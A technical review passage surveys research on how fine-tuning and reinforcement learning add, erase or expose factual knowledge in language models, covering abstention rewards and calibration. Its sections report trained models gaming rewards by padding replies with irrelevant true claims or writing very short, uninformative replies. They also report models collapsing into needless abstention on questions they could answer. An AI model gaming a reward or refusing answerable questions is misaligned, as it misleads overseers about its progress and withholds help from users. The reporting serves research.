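A linear formula fits these results well (R² = 0.86). Predicted test accuracy is 36.9 per cent, plus 7.3 points multiplied by the share of the dataset made up of known facts the model has fitted, minus 8.3 points multiplied by the share made up of Unknown facts it has fitted. If half the dataset is Unknown, fitting that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured fall, from 43.0 per cent at the peak to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes, was also 4.2 points.

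Long training might have caused this decline by itself, so Gekhman and colleagues also removed the Unknown examples and trained on the rest. Removing them made almost no difference to peak accuracy, but after 50 passes the models trained without them had lost very little accuracy. The Unknown examples therefore caused most of the decline.

Early stopping therefore protects old knowledge by ending the training before the model has learned the new facts. That suits a developer whose data contains unfamiliar facts by accident, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants the model to learn the dose.

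### Why new facts damage old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on other HighlyKnown facts held out of training. They use "hallucination" to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before training. They also call this "factual forgetting", which is clearer because a hallucination can also concern something the model never knew.

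In the first pass or two, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. As it then learned the new facts, its accuracy fell by about 15 points. When the team trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent throughout. The fall was larger for held-out MaybeKnown facts, which the model had recalled only unreliably, with accuracy dropping from about 64 to 43 per cent.

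There are at least three possible explanations. SFT on unfamiliar facts may teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. The model may be running out of storage. Or the new facts may interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations.

To separate these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than 4 points with random identifiers, however many facts the team added. A storage limit should have caused similar losses in both cases, and so should a general habit of guessing, since both sets were equally unfamiliar.

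They then made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random tokens. With 10,000 facts of each type, the losses were 2.1 points for random identifiers, 3.8 for names with two random pieces, 7.2 for names with one, and 10.3 for unaltered invented names. Before any fine-tuning, the model's representations of the types with larger losses were already more similar to those of real cities.

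Their mathematical account treats the model as a store that links a vector for each subject, its key $k$, to an output direction $u$ for the answer. Suppose one training step teaches the model that a new subject $j$ has the answer $a$. For an old subject $h$, the step changes the logit of any answer $y$ by approximately

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\ u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets are inner products. The last factor measures how much the two subjects' keys overlap. Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece also pushes it towards placing Milan there, because the two keys are similar. Training it to place Loc_fcfb46ee in Greece has little effect on Milan. The model forgets Milan's country when the accumulated pushes exceed the lead that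 "Italy" had over the next most likely answer. This would also explain why MaybeKnown facts are forgotten more, since their lead starts smaller.

The evidence for interference is good but leaves some questions open. A model could produce a similar pattern by learning to guess only about subjects that look like place names. Gekhman and colleagues also found harm on types of question that were absent from the training data, though the effect was smaller. Fitting Unknown facts had a coefficient of −3.0 on those types, compared with −8.3 on the trained types. The experiment with invented places used only one type of question, so it cannot explain why the harm spread to others.

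If the result carries over to medicine, new drugs could be a hard case. Drugs of the same class often share part of their names, such as "-statin" or "-mab", so training a model on a new drug may interfere with what it knows about the older drugs that doctors might confuse it with.

### Learning new facts with less forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by adding a self-distillation penalty to the SFT loss:

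$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass through the known facts. By then it had learned the format but none of the new facts. At each token of the training examples, the penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from the teacher's. Unlike in self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the training text comes from the dataset, and the teacher receives no extra input.

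With $\lambda$ = 1, accuracy on held-out known facts ended about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93 per cent of the new facts. A larger $\lambda$ reduced forgetting further, but the model needed many more passes to learn the new facts.

| What the team trained | New facts learned | Held-out known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
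| All weights, with the self-distillation penalty | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Small added matrices (LoRA, rank 64) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, known facts only | – | 95.8% |

The penalty worked better than every method that restrains the weights directly, including LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The interference account would explain this, because a limit on how far the weights move restricts them equally in every direction, whereas a penalty on the outputs restricts the changes that alter answers. The team also applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position and got nearly the same protection, while applying it to 76 random tokens gave none.

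Training only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, also prevented forgetting, but with this method the model learned the format and almost none of the new facts. This is useful when a law firm wants to teach a model a style of answering without teaching it the facts in the examples. The method may need adjusting for larger models. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights still caused forgetting, and the team had to train only one of the attention block's weight matrices. The self-distillation penalty worked on both models without such a change.

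These experiments used short, isolated facts. For a more realistic test, the team fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only in passing. Ordinary SFT left accuracy on held-out facts 7.4 points below the highest value reached in any run. The gap was 1.7 points with the penalty and 0.9 points with attention-only training. A judge model preferred the trained model's replies to reference replies 50.5 per cent of the time after ordinary SFT, 52.3 per cent with the penalty and 47.2 per cent with attention-only training, so the penalty did not make the replies worse.

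The Alpaca result agrees with the controlled one but is weaker. The test had only 229 factual questions, and ordinary SFT lost just 2.6 points from its own starting score, or about six questions. Realistic instruction data may therefore do much less damage than a dataset in which half the examples are new facts.

Neither study shows that a model can use what it has learned, because the figures for new facts come from the training questions themselves. A model that reproduces a new drug's dose when asked directly might still fail to apply it in a question about a particular patient.

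### Limiting SFT to what the model knows

Developers who don't need to add facts can remove those unfamiliar to the model from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of doing this on about 3,500 instruction examples, mainly with the base model Qwen 3 4B. Two methods replace the original answers to factual questions with ones the base model writes itself. The first, FLAME, uses these answers unchanged, while the second checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other two methods keep the original answers but cut claims from them. One of these, UNIT-cut, removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.

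The last method, Recall Rewrite, is the most thorough. A stronger model splits each answer into claims and writes five questions about every claim that depends on knowledge. The base model answers each question twice. A claim passes if at least two of the questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. The stronger model then rewrites the answer without the claims that failed, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left. About 79 per cent of the claims that depended on knowledge passed.

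The team tested the trained models by asking for biographies of 500 people and checking every claim against the person's Wikipedia page.

| Answers used for SFT | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Base model's own answers (FLAME) | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Base model's own answers, checked | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Originals without low-probability claims (UNIT-cut) | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
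| Originals without claims the model cannot recall (Recall Rewrite) | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

Recall Rewrite produced the most reliable biographies, but the model refused half of the requests. The figures imply that the number of unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while the number of supported claims also fell by half. The team's main score for factual accuracy rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but that score counts a refusal as fully accurate. UNIT-cut may be better for a developer who needs the model to keep answering, because it removed nearly a third of the unsupported claims and kept almost all of the supported ones.

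FLAME's failure also shows that a model's own answers are not a reliable guide to what it knows. They contain its existing errors, and SFT on those answers reinforces the errors.

Becker and colleagues tested whether unfamiliar claims were the cause by varying the share of known claims in the training answers while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. When the training answers contained only known claims, 51.8 per cent of the claims in the biographies were supported. The figure was 39.5 per cent when half the training claims were unknown and 39.1 per cent when all of them were. Unfamiliar claims appear to cause harm, but not in proportion to their share, since replacing half of them with known claims brought almost no benefit. The answers with more unknown claims also contained fewer claims overall, which may have affected the result.

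A developer can also filter training facts too strictly. Gekhman and colleagues got better overall accuracy from training on MaybeKnown facts (43.6 per cent) than on HighlyKnown ones (40.5 per cent), because the model became better at recalling facts it held less firmly. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown facts, accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts fell from around 16 per cent to 5 per cent. The best training examples for recall seem to be facts the model holds but does not produce reliably.

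### Whether reinforcement learning adds facts

Reinforcement learning helps with those half-accessible facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. Another language model compared each reply with the known answer, and the reward was 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, which makes this RLVR. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the team removed test questions that asked about the same fact as a training question.

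Reinforcement learning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent. Accuracy was 29.5 per cent after SFT on the correct answers and 30.5 per cent after DPO. Across the three models and three of the four question sets, reinforcement learning produced an average relative gain of about 27 per cent. None of these gains can come from memorising the test facts, since the models never received a reward for them.

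Most of the improvement came from answers that the models could already produce occasionally. The team sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions test question before training. Training corrected about 52 per cent of the model's initial failures where 9 to 16 of the sampled answers were correct, compared with 6 to 13 per cent where none was. With up to 256 attempts per question, the original models nearly matched the trained ones. This resembles what Yue and colleagues found for mathematics, where RLVR mainly made existing solutions more likely.

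One result seems to conflict with the sampling limit, the rule that a model cannot learn from correct answers it never generates. Yang and colleagues trained separate models on different groups of questions. Questions with no correct answer among the 128 samples made up only about 18 per cent of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83 per cent of the full gain. Questions with 3 to 64 correct samples gave 70 per cent, and easier ones 31 per cent. (These figures add up to more than 100 because the groups partly teach the same thing.)

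Counting attempts over the whole of training resolves the conflict. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.005, 128 samples will all miss it 53 per cent of the time, but 1,000 samples will include it at least once 99 per cent of the time. The team did see the reward on these questions start close to zero and climb steadily. So a developer should not discard a question just because a first round of sampling finds no correct answer.

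However, a rising reward on a training question does not prove that the model had learned the fact before reinforcement learning. If only twenty doses are plausible for a new medicine, a model that guesses will sometimes give the right one, and the reward then reinforces that guess. Reinforcement learning has then added a fact that SFT would have supplied directly. Better performance on held-out questions is stronger evidence of improved recall, because the model was never rewarded for answering them.

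On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions, the three models started at 3.6 to 5.4 per cent, and no method meaningfully improved their scores. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of correct answers to reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because questions with no correct answer in 128 samples worked well as training data elsewhere. It seems more likely that the models had never stored most of the SimpleQA facts, although the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

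Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found the same pattern in a larger model that reasons before it answers. They trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions, again with a reward for matching the known answer. This training raised accuracy on new trivia questions by 9.9 points, compared with 3.7 for SFT on the model's own correct reasoning. It raised accuracy by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and by only 0.6 on SimpleQA. Requiring replies to match the reference answer exactly inflated the trivia gain to 27.1 points, much of which came from the model learning to give a short answer in the expected form.

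Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a stricter test. They trained each model on facts that it got wrong and that did not appear in large text collections, which they used as a stand-in for its pre-training data. They then tested it on facts about different types of relation, which it also got wrong but which appeared often in those collections. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these common facts from 0 to 10.1 per cent for Qwen3-8B and to 7.1 per cent for a 30-billion-parameter model, while accuracy after SFT on the same data stayed below 1 per cent. Reinforcement learning had made stored facts easier to retrieve, even though it trained the models on other facts, but they still answered about nine in ten of the common facts incorrectly.

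The two teams disagree about what produces the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tried SFT on the model's own correct answers, regenerated for every batch, and reached 9.6 per cent, nearly as good as GRPO. With a similar method, Yang and colleagues reached only 36.7 per cent on Natural Questions with Llama, well short of GRPO's 46.4. Both teams found that the model has to train on its own newly generated answers. It is still unclear whether lowering the probability of wrong answers also helps with factual recall.

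A better prompt can sometimes replace training. Zhang and colleagues asked models for the meaning of medical codes, such as 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. Asked directly, DeepSeek-V3 got 54.1 per cent right, and its reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-R1 got 77.8 per cent. When prompted to work down the code hierarchy from chapter to section to code, V3 rose to 71.7 per cent and R1 to 79.2 per cent. V3 had evidently learned the meanings of many codes that it got wrong when asked directly. A hospital can try such a prompt in an afternoon, and if it works, the model had already learned the facts.

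### Continued pre-training and retrieval

When a fact is missing, the main alternative to SFT is continued pre-training, in which developers go back to next-token prediction on a large body of text from the field before post-training. Becker and colleagues point out that models need to be trained on a fact many times to learn it reliably, and SFT datasets are usually too small for that.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, describes doing this for industrial procurement. Buyers write, for example, "16674" when they mean GB/T 16674, a Chinese standard for flanged bolts, and a model that has not learned the standard may take "16674" for a product number. The team started from a Qwen base model with 35 billion parameters and assembled about 100 billion tokens of text. About 40 billion came from the field, including technical standards and records of real purchases, and the other 60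 billion were general text, included to limit forgetting.

The team based their changes to the industrial text on the problems they saw. Much of the text was in the stiff language of standards, so they had a model rewrite documents in ten genres and eight styles. They corrected outdated or false statements in some documents. They also generated questions from the documents, found the ones that the model being trained answered badly, and added those questions to the training data along with correct answers.

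The team then applied the same SFT to the new model and to the original base model, and tested both on turning buyers' requests into structured catalogue fields. The model with continued pre-training matched the reference exactly in 14.83 per cent of 4,747 cases, compared with 11.86 per cent for SFT alone, a difference of 2.97 points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.11 to 3.86). On multiple-choice questions about buyers' requirements, accuracy rose from 79.9 to 82.9 per cent.

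This is a modest improvement for so much training, and exact matches remained rare. The comparison doesn't show that continued pre-training is better than SFT at teaching the same facts, because the SFT-only model never saw the industrial documents. The task also tests vocabulary and reasoning, not only facts.

Small-scale trials of the recipe suggest that presenting the same facts in varied forms helped more than choosing questions the model had failed. On a 4-billion-parameter model, training on the raw documents raised the score on a test of industrial knowledge by 2.5 points, and training on versions in many genres and styles raised it by 6.7. On a scale from 0 to 5, judges gave the model's answers 2.159 after training on documents alone, 2.206 after adding random questions, and 2.217 after adding questions it had answered badly.

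The Alibaba team's *IndustryLLM* keeps stable knowledge, such as units, terminology and which parts fit together, in the model's weights. The system looks up stock levels, prices, suppliers' certificates and the latest revisions of standards in records for each request. If the records don't show that a pump can handle a certain chemical, the proposed procedure marks the requirement as unknown instead of treating the pump as suitable. A hospital could divide its knowledge in the same way, training the model on how a class of drugs works and looking up the current dose of a newly approved one.

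## Confident answers to questions the model cannot answer

A language model that invents precedents for a solicitor needs training to answer "I don't know" when it cannot identify a real one. Ordinary training discourages this, because most training data and scoring rules treat "I don't know" as no better than a wrong answer.

### Why training favours guessing

SFT datasets usually pair each question with a complete answer. Every such example lowers the logit of "I don't know" (by 0.05 in the dosing example), and no example raises it. The loss is computed the same way whether or not the model could have known the answer, so the model learns to answer in both cases.

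In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how SFT affected abstention in Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. When the prompt told the model to abstain if uncertain, it abstained on 32.5 per cent of the test questions and got 44.5 per cent wrong. After SFT on the correct answers to other questions, it never abstained and got 69.9 per cent wrong. Its correct answers rose by only 7.1 percentage points, so most of the former abstentions had become errors.

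A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else has the same bias. If the model's best guess is right with probability $q$, guessing earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so abstaining is never the better choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that under pass-or-fail grading, any answer with a chance of passing has a higher expected score than abstaining.

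When Gao and colleagues ran GRPO with this reward, abstention fell to zero in both models. Qwen's errors rose from 44.5 to 63.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B had abstained on only 6 per cent of questions before training, and its errors fell from 55.3 to 43.7 per cent because training improved its recall. Rewarding only correctness can therefore reduce false answers in a model that rarely abstained, but the model then guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer.

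### Rewards that favour abstention

The simplest change is to score a correct answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the dosing example, the average reward is then 0.20 − 0.75, or −0.55. The average gradient on each answer's logit equals the answer's probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds that average.

| Reward for correct / "I don't know" / wrong | 300 mg (correct) | 500 mg | 150 mg | "I don't know" |
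|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 / 0 / 0 | +0.16 | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | +0.31 | −0.27 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

With the second reward, the probability of "I don't know" rises while wrong answers are more likely than correct ones. As 300 mg, the correct dose, becomes more likely, the average reward rises above zero and the probability of "I don't know" starts to fall. If the model never samples the correct dose, the average reward stays negative and the probability of "I don't know" keeps rising.

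The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident the model should be before it answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with probability $q$ of being correct then earns $q - \lambda(1-q)$ on average, which is positive only if $q$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent confident, and with a penalty of 9, more than 90 per cent.

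In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models using GRPO and the +1/0/−1 reward. A judge model compared each reply with a known answer, so the method is RLVR. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web pages, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. For comparison, they also ran GRPO with a reward of −1 for both abstentions and errors.

With Llama-3.1-8B and retrieved documents, the model trained with the two-way reward, which treats abstention as an error, averaged 47.7 per cent wrong answers and 52.2 per cent right. The model trained with the three-way reward averaged 18.8 per cent wrong and 44.4 per cent right. Changing one number in the reward reduced wrong answers by 29 percentage points and right answers by 8. On CRAG, the three-way reward reduced errors from 43.5 per cent before training to 19.4 per cent. On a subset of questions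 that almost no method could answer, the model trained with this reward abstained 84.5 per cent of the time, while the models trained by SFT or with the two-way reward answered nearly all of them wrongly.

The result depended on how replies were checked. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with a simple rule, the trained model abstained on almost everything and got almost no questions right. A strict rule probably marks many correct replies as wrong, so answering earns less reward on average than abstaining, even when the model could answer correctly.

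### Checking long answers against the web

A biography has no single reference answer and may contain thirty claims. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a reward for such replies, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), and compares it with SFT and DPO on two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The prompts come from real conversations with OpenAI's models. Before training, a web search based on the dataset's reply to each prompt collects up to ten pages. During training, a program retrieves the eight passages from these pages that are most relevant to the model's new reply, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole reply with them. The reward, which uses no human preferences, is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none. GRPO then trains the model on this reward, with a KL penalty.

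An omission is not a contradiction, so "I don't know" gets a reward of 1, the same as a correct answer (last row of the table above). Because the rewards are equal, the exact solution to the RL objective keeps the two answers in their original ratio, which is 4 to 1 in the dosing example. With a very weak KL penalty, the model would give the correct dose, 300 mg, 80 per cent of the time and abstain 20 per cent of the time. If the correct dose had a starting probability of 0.001, the model would abstain 98 per cent of the time. The method therefore relies on a starting model that occasionally abstains.

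For the SFT and DPO arms, the starting model generated eight answers to each prompt. The team scored them with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and calculates the percentage that the stored pages support. SFT used the answer with the highest score. DPO used the two answers with the largest difference in score, provided their lengths differed by less than 10 per cent. Both arms were therefore off-policy. The team also ran GRPO with two other rewards, VeriScore and a judge model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10.

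| Training | 8B, long answers | 8B, short answers | 4B, long answers | 4B, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| RL, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| RL, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

The figures for long answers are the percentage of claims that were wrong, averaged over biographies and a second set covering many subjects. The figures for short answers are the percentage of questions the model answered wrongly, averaged over PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a science test. On the 8B model, SFT lowered the error rate for long answers by 1.0 percentage points, DPO by 8.5 and Binary RAR by 24.4.

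Abstention produced most of the improvement on short answers. The 8B model trained with Binary RAR abstained on 55.2 per cent of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent. When the prompt required an answer, it answered 20.6 per cent correctly, against 20.2 per cent before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Of the two factual rewards, Binary RAR reduced general reply quality far less than VeriScore. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares replies to everyday requests, the 8B model's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR, a relative loss of 1.4 per cent. With VeriScore it fell to 42.2, a loss of 22.8 per cent. A model can raise its VeriScore by adding true but irrelevant statements or by keeping to generalities, and the trained model did both. Quality still suffered when the researchers converted VeriScore to 1 or 0 with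 a cut-off at 0.5. They attribute Binary RAR's smaller loss to its judging each reply as a whole.

Binary RAR made replies shorter. Biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, although the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). The reward favours short replies because each additional claim is another chance to fail. If each claim is right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a reply with 10 claims passes 35 per cent of the time and one with 30 passes 4 per cent. In a run with a weaker KL penalty, the model exploited this by writing very short, uninformative replies.

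### When the preferred answer is false

Preference data can also teach a model to make confident false statements, because people often prefer a fluent, assured reply to a correct one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, using pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. They had GPT-4o-mini label each reply as factual or hallucinated and added false versions of correct replies, for a total of 45,000 pairs.

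Ordinary DPO on general preferences raised the hallucination rate in five of seven models and lowered it in the other two. The rate rose from 18.2 to 23.8 per cent in Qwen2-7B, for example, and fell from 42.4 to 30.2 per cent in Qwen3-8B.

The team's variant, F-DPO, makes two changes. If the preferred reply is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. It also demands a wider gap for pairs in which only the preferred reply is factual:

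$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h]\big)$$

The function $g$ is the same as in the DPO loss. $\Delta h$ is 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others. Here $\lambda$ is the size of the extra gap, which the team set to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses weight as its gap widens, but a pair with the extra term keeps most of its weight until the gap approaches $\lambda$.

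F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate to 8.2 per cent for Qwen2-7B and 8.4 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Swapping the labels without changing the loss lowered Qwen2-7B's rate slightly, to 17.6 per cent.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so F-DPO may partly have trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates well. On AlpacaEval prompts, the differences between methods were tiny, and Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 1.7 to 3.0 per cent after F-DPO. TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, provides better evidence because its multiple-choice form needs no judge. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0 per cent before training, 47.2 after ordinary DPO and 58.5 after F-DPO.

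Tian and colleagues used factual accuracy to choose DPO pairs in 2023, and FLAME did so in 2024 with separate rewards for accuracy and for following instructions. In law, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT and DPO on the same data. After DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model gave the better of two replies the higher probability for 72.7 per cent of pairs on one test and 91.7 per cent on another; after SFT, the figures were 60.3 and 58.3 per cent. However, DPO trains the model to make this ranking, and a model can rank two replies correctly while both become less likely. These figures therefore don't show how often the model would invent a legal case when writing its own reply.

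### Needless abstention

Gao and colleagues compared seven approaches by training on Natural Questions and testing on questions on other subjects, including biomedical questions from BioASQ. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how large a trade-off each approach requires to reduce errors.

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 55.8% | 0.3% | 43.9% |
| SFT on correct answers | 53.4% | 0.0% | 46.6% |
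| SFT with "I don't know" for uncertain questions (R-Tuning) | 27.9% | 65.6% | 6.5% |
| DPO on pairs that include abstentions (RLKF) | 43.3% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| GRPO, 1 for correct and 0 otherwise | 66.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| GRPO, +1/0/−1 (as in TruthRL) | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% |

The three-way reward removed nine in ten errors, but it also removed almost a third of the correct answers. On Natural Questions, it led Qwen2.5-7B to abstain 83 per cent of the time. Gao and colleagues trace this to groups of sampled answers that contain only errors and abstentions, which are common early in training. Abstention has a positive advantage in all of these groups, and learning stops once the model abstains in every sample.

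KARL rewards abstention with +1 if none of the answers sampled for a question is correct, and otherwise gives it −1, the same as an error. Training begins with a mixture of this reward and the simple correctness reward, so that the model improves its recall before it learns when to abstain. However, the rule can favour guessing even when the model is usually wrong. If a model is right 10 per cent of the time, a group of eight samples contains a correct answer 57 per cent of the time, and the reward then discourages abstention.

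Which result is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the BioASQ figures, KARL beats the three-way reward unless one wrong answer does more harm than about 3.4 correct answers do good. For drug doses, a hospital might well judge the harm to be greater than that.

SFT can cause even more needless abstention. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was correct, and ran SFT on the result. The trained model abstained on 91.3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0 to 2.4 per cent. The model trained by reinforcement learning got 84.6 per cent of them right.

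Small changes in the abstention reward can have large effects. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used GRPO to train two small models on medical entrance exam questions that offered four options plus "I don't know". A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. The break-even column below shows the probability of being correct above which answering earns more, on average, than abstaining.

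| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even | Granite 2B: correct / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At −0.5, a blind guess among four options breaks even, so abstaining gave neither model an advantage. The test had only about 100 questions, but the jump in Granite's abstentions is far too large to be due to chance.

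*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory that fits this pattern. It shows that a model can collapse into abstention if answering every question would earn less on average than abstaining. Granite got 46.8 per cent of the questions right before training, below the 50 per cent needed to break even when abstaining earns a reward of 0. Qwen started at 67.5 per cent and did not collapse.

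In their account, the hard questions cause the model to abstain on easy ones too, because all questions share the same weights. The KL penalty cannot stop this because, if the model answers with probability $p$, the gradients of both the reward and the penalty contain the factor $p(1-p)$ and vanish as $p$ approaches zero. The average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

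Che and colleagues demonstrated this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering the easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01, although the model still got at least 94 per cent of them right when forced to answer. When the team removed the reward signal only from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed and took more than 6,000 steps to recover. The team built the mixture to meet the condition for collapse and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so ordinary training may be less prone to collapse. They suggest that TruthRL avoided the collapse because its training questions, which came with documents, probably did not meet the condition.

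Raising the penalty for errors may not have the intended effect either. Suppose seven of eight sampled replies abstain and one is wrong. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the wrong reply has an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, and a single correct reply would have +2.65. On questions the model rarely answers, the break-even confidence is therefore 50 per cent whatever the penalty, even if a hospital sets it at 9 to require 90 per cent.

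*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining while training search agents. The reward is higher for questions the model is less likely to get right, and lower when the model abstains too often across a batch.

A reward for abstention may also have no effect because the model abstains too rarely to receive it. On open-ended mathematics problems, Jha and colleagues' Granite model said "I don't know" 0.03 per cent of the time, and the rate was zero after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstention. SFT with "I don't know" as the answer to a random 30 per cent of the exam questions made the model abstain often enough for the reward to affect it. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstention, this model abstained on 39 per cent of the mathematics problems and got 26 per cent wrong. But it got only 35 per cent right, compared with 66 per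 cent after reinforcement learning without the SFT stage.

### Confidence after post-training

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a confidence level with its answer. It is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Researchers measure confidence either from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers or from a figure it generates as text.

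*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and RLHF tend to reduce calibration even when they improve accuracy. Instruction-tuned models are also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes one cause in RLHF, which is that reward models often give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct, and training passes this bias on to the language model.

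RLVR does not have this rater bias, but it can also produce overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence and reasoning accuracy, but also increased its calibration error on a competition test from 0.312 to 0.362. Rewarding only correctness does not encourage lower confidence in wrong answers. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that GRPO also makes confidence less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The paper's modified objective prevented this in two mathematics models and matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy.

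Che and colleagues propose using confidence to avoid the abstention collapse. In training, the model must always answer and report a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the Brier score, which is highest on average when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. After deployment, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. A hospital could then demand 90 per cent confidence for doses and 60 per cent for general questions without retraining.

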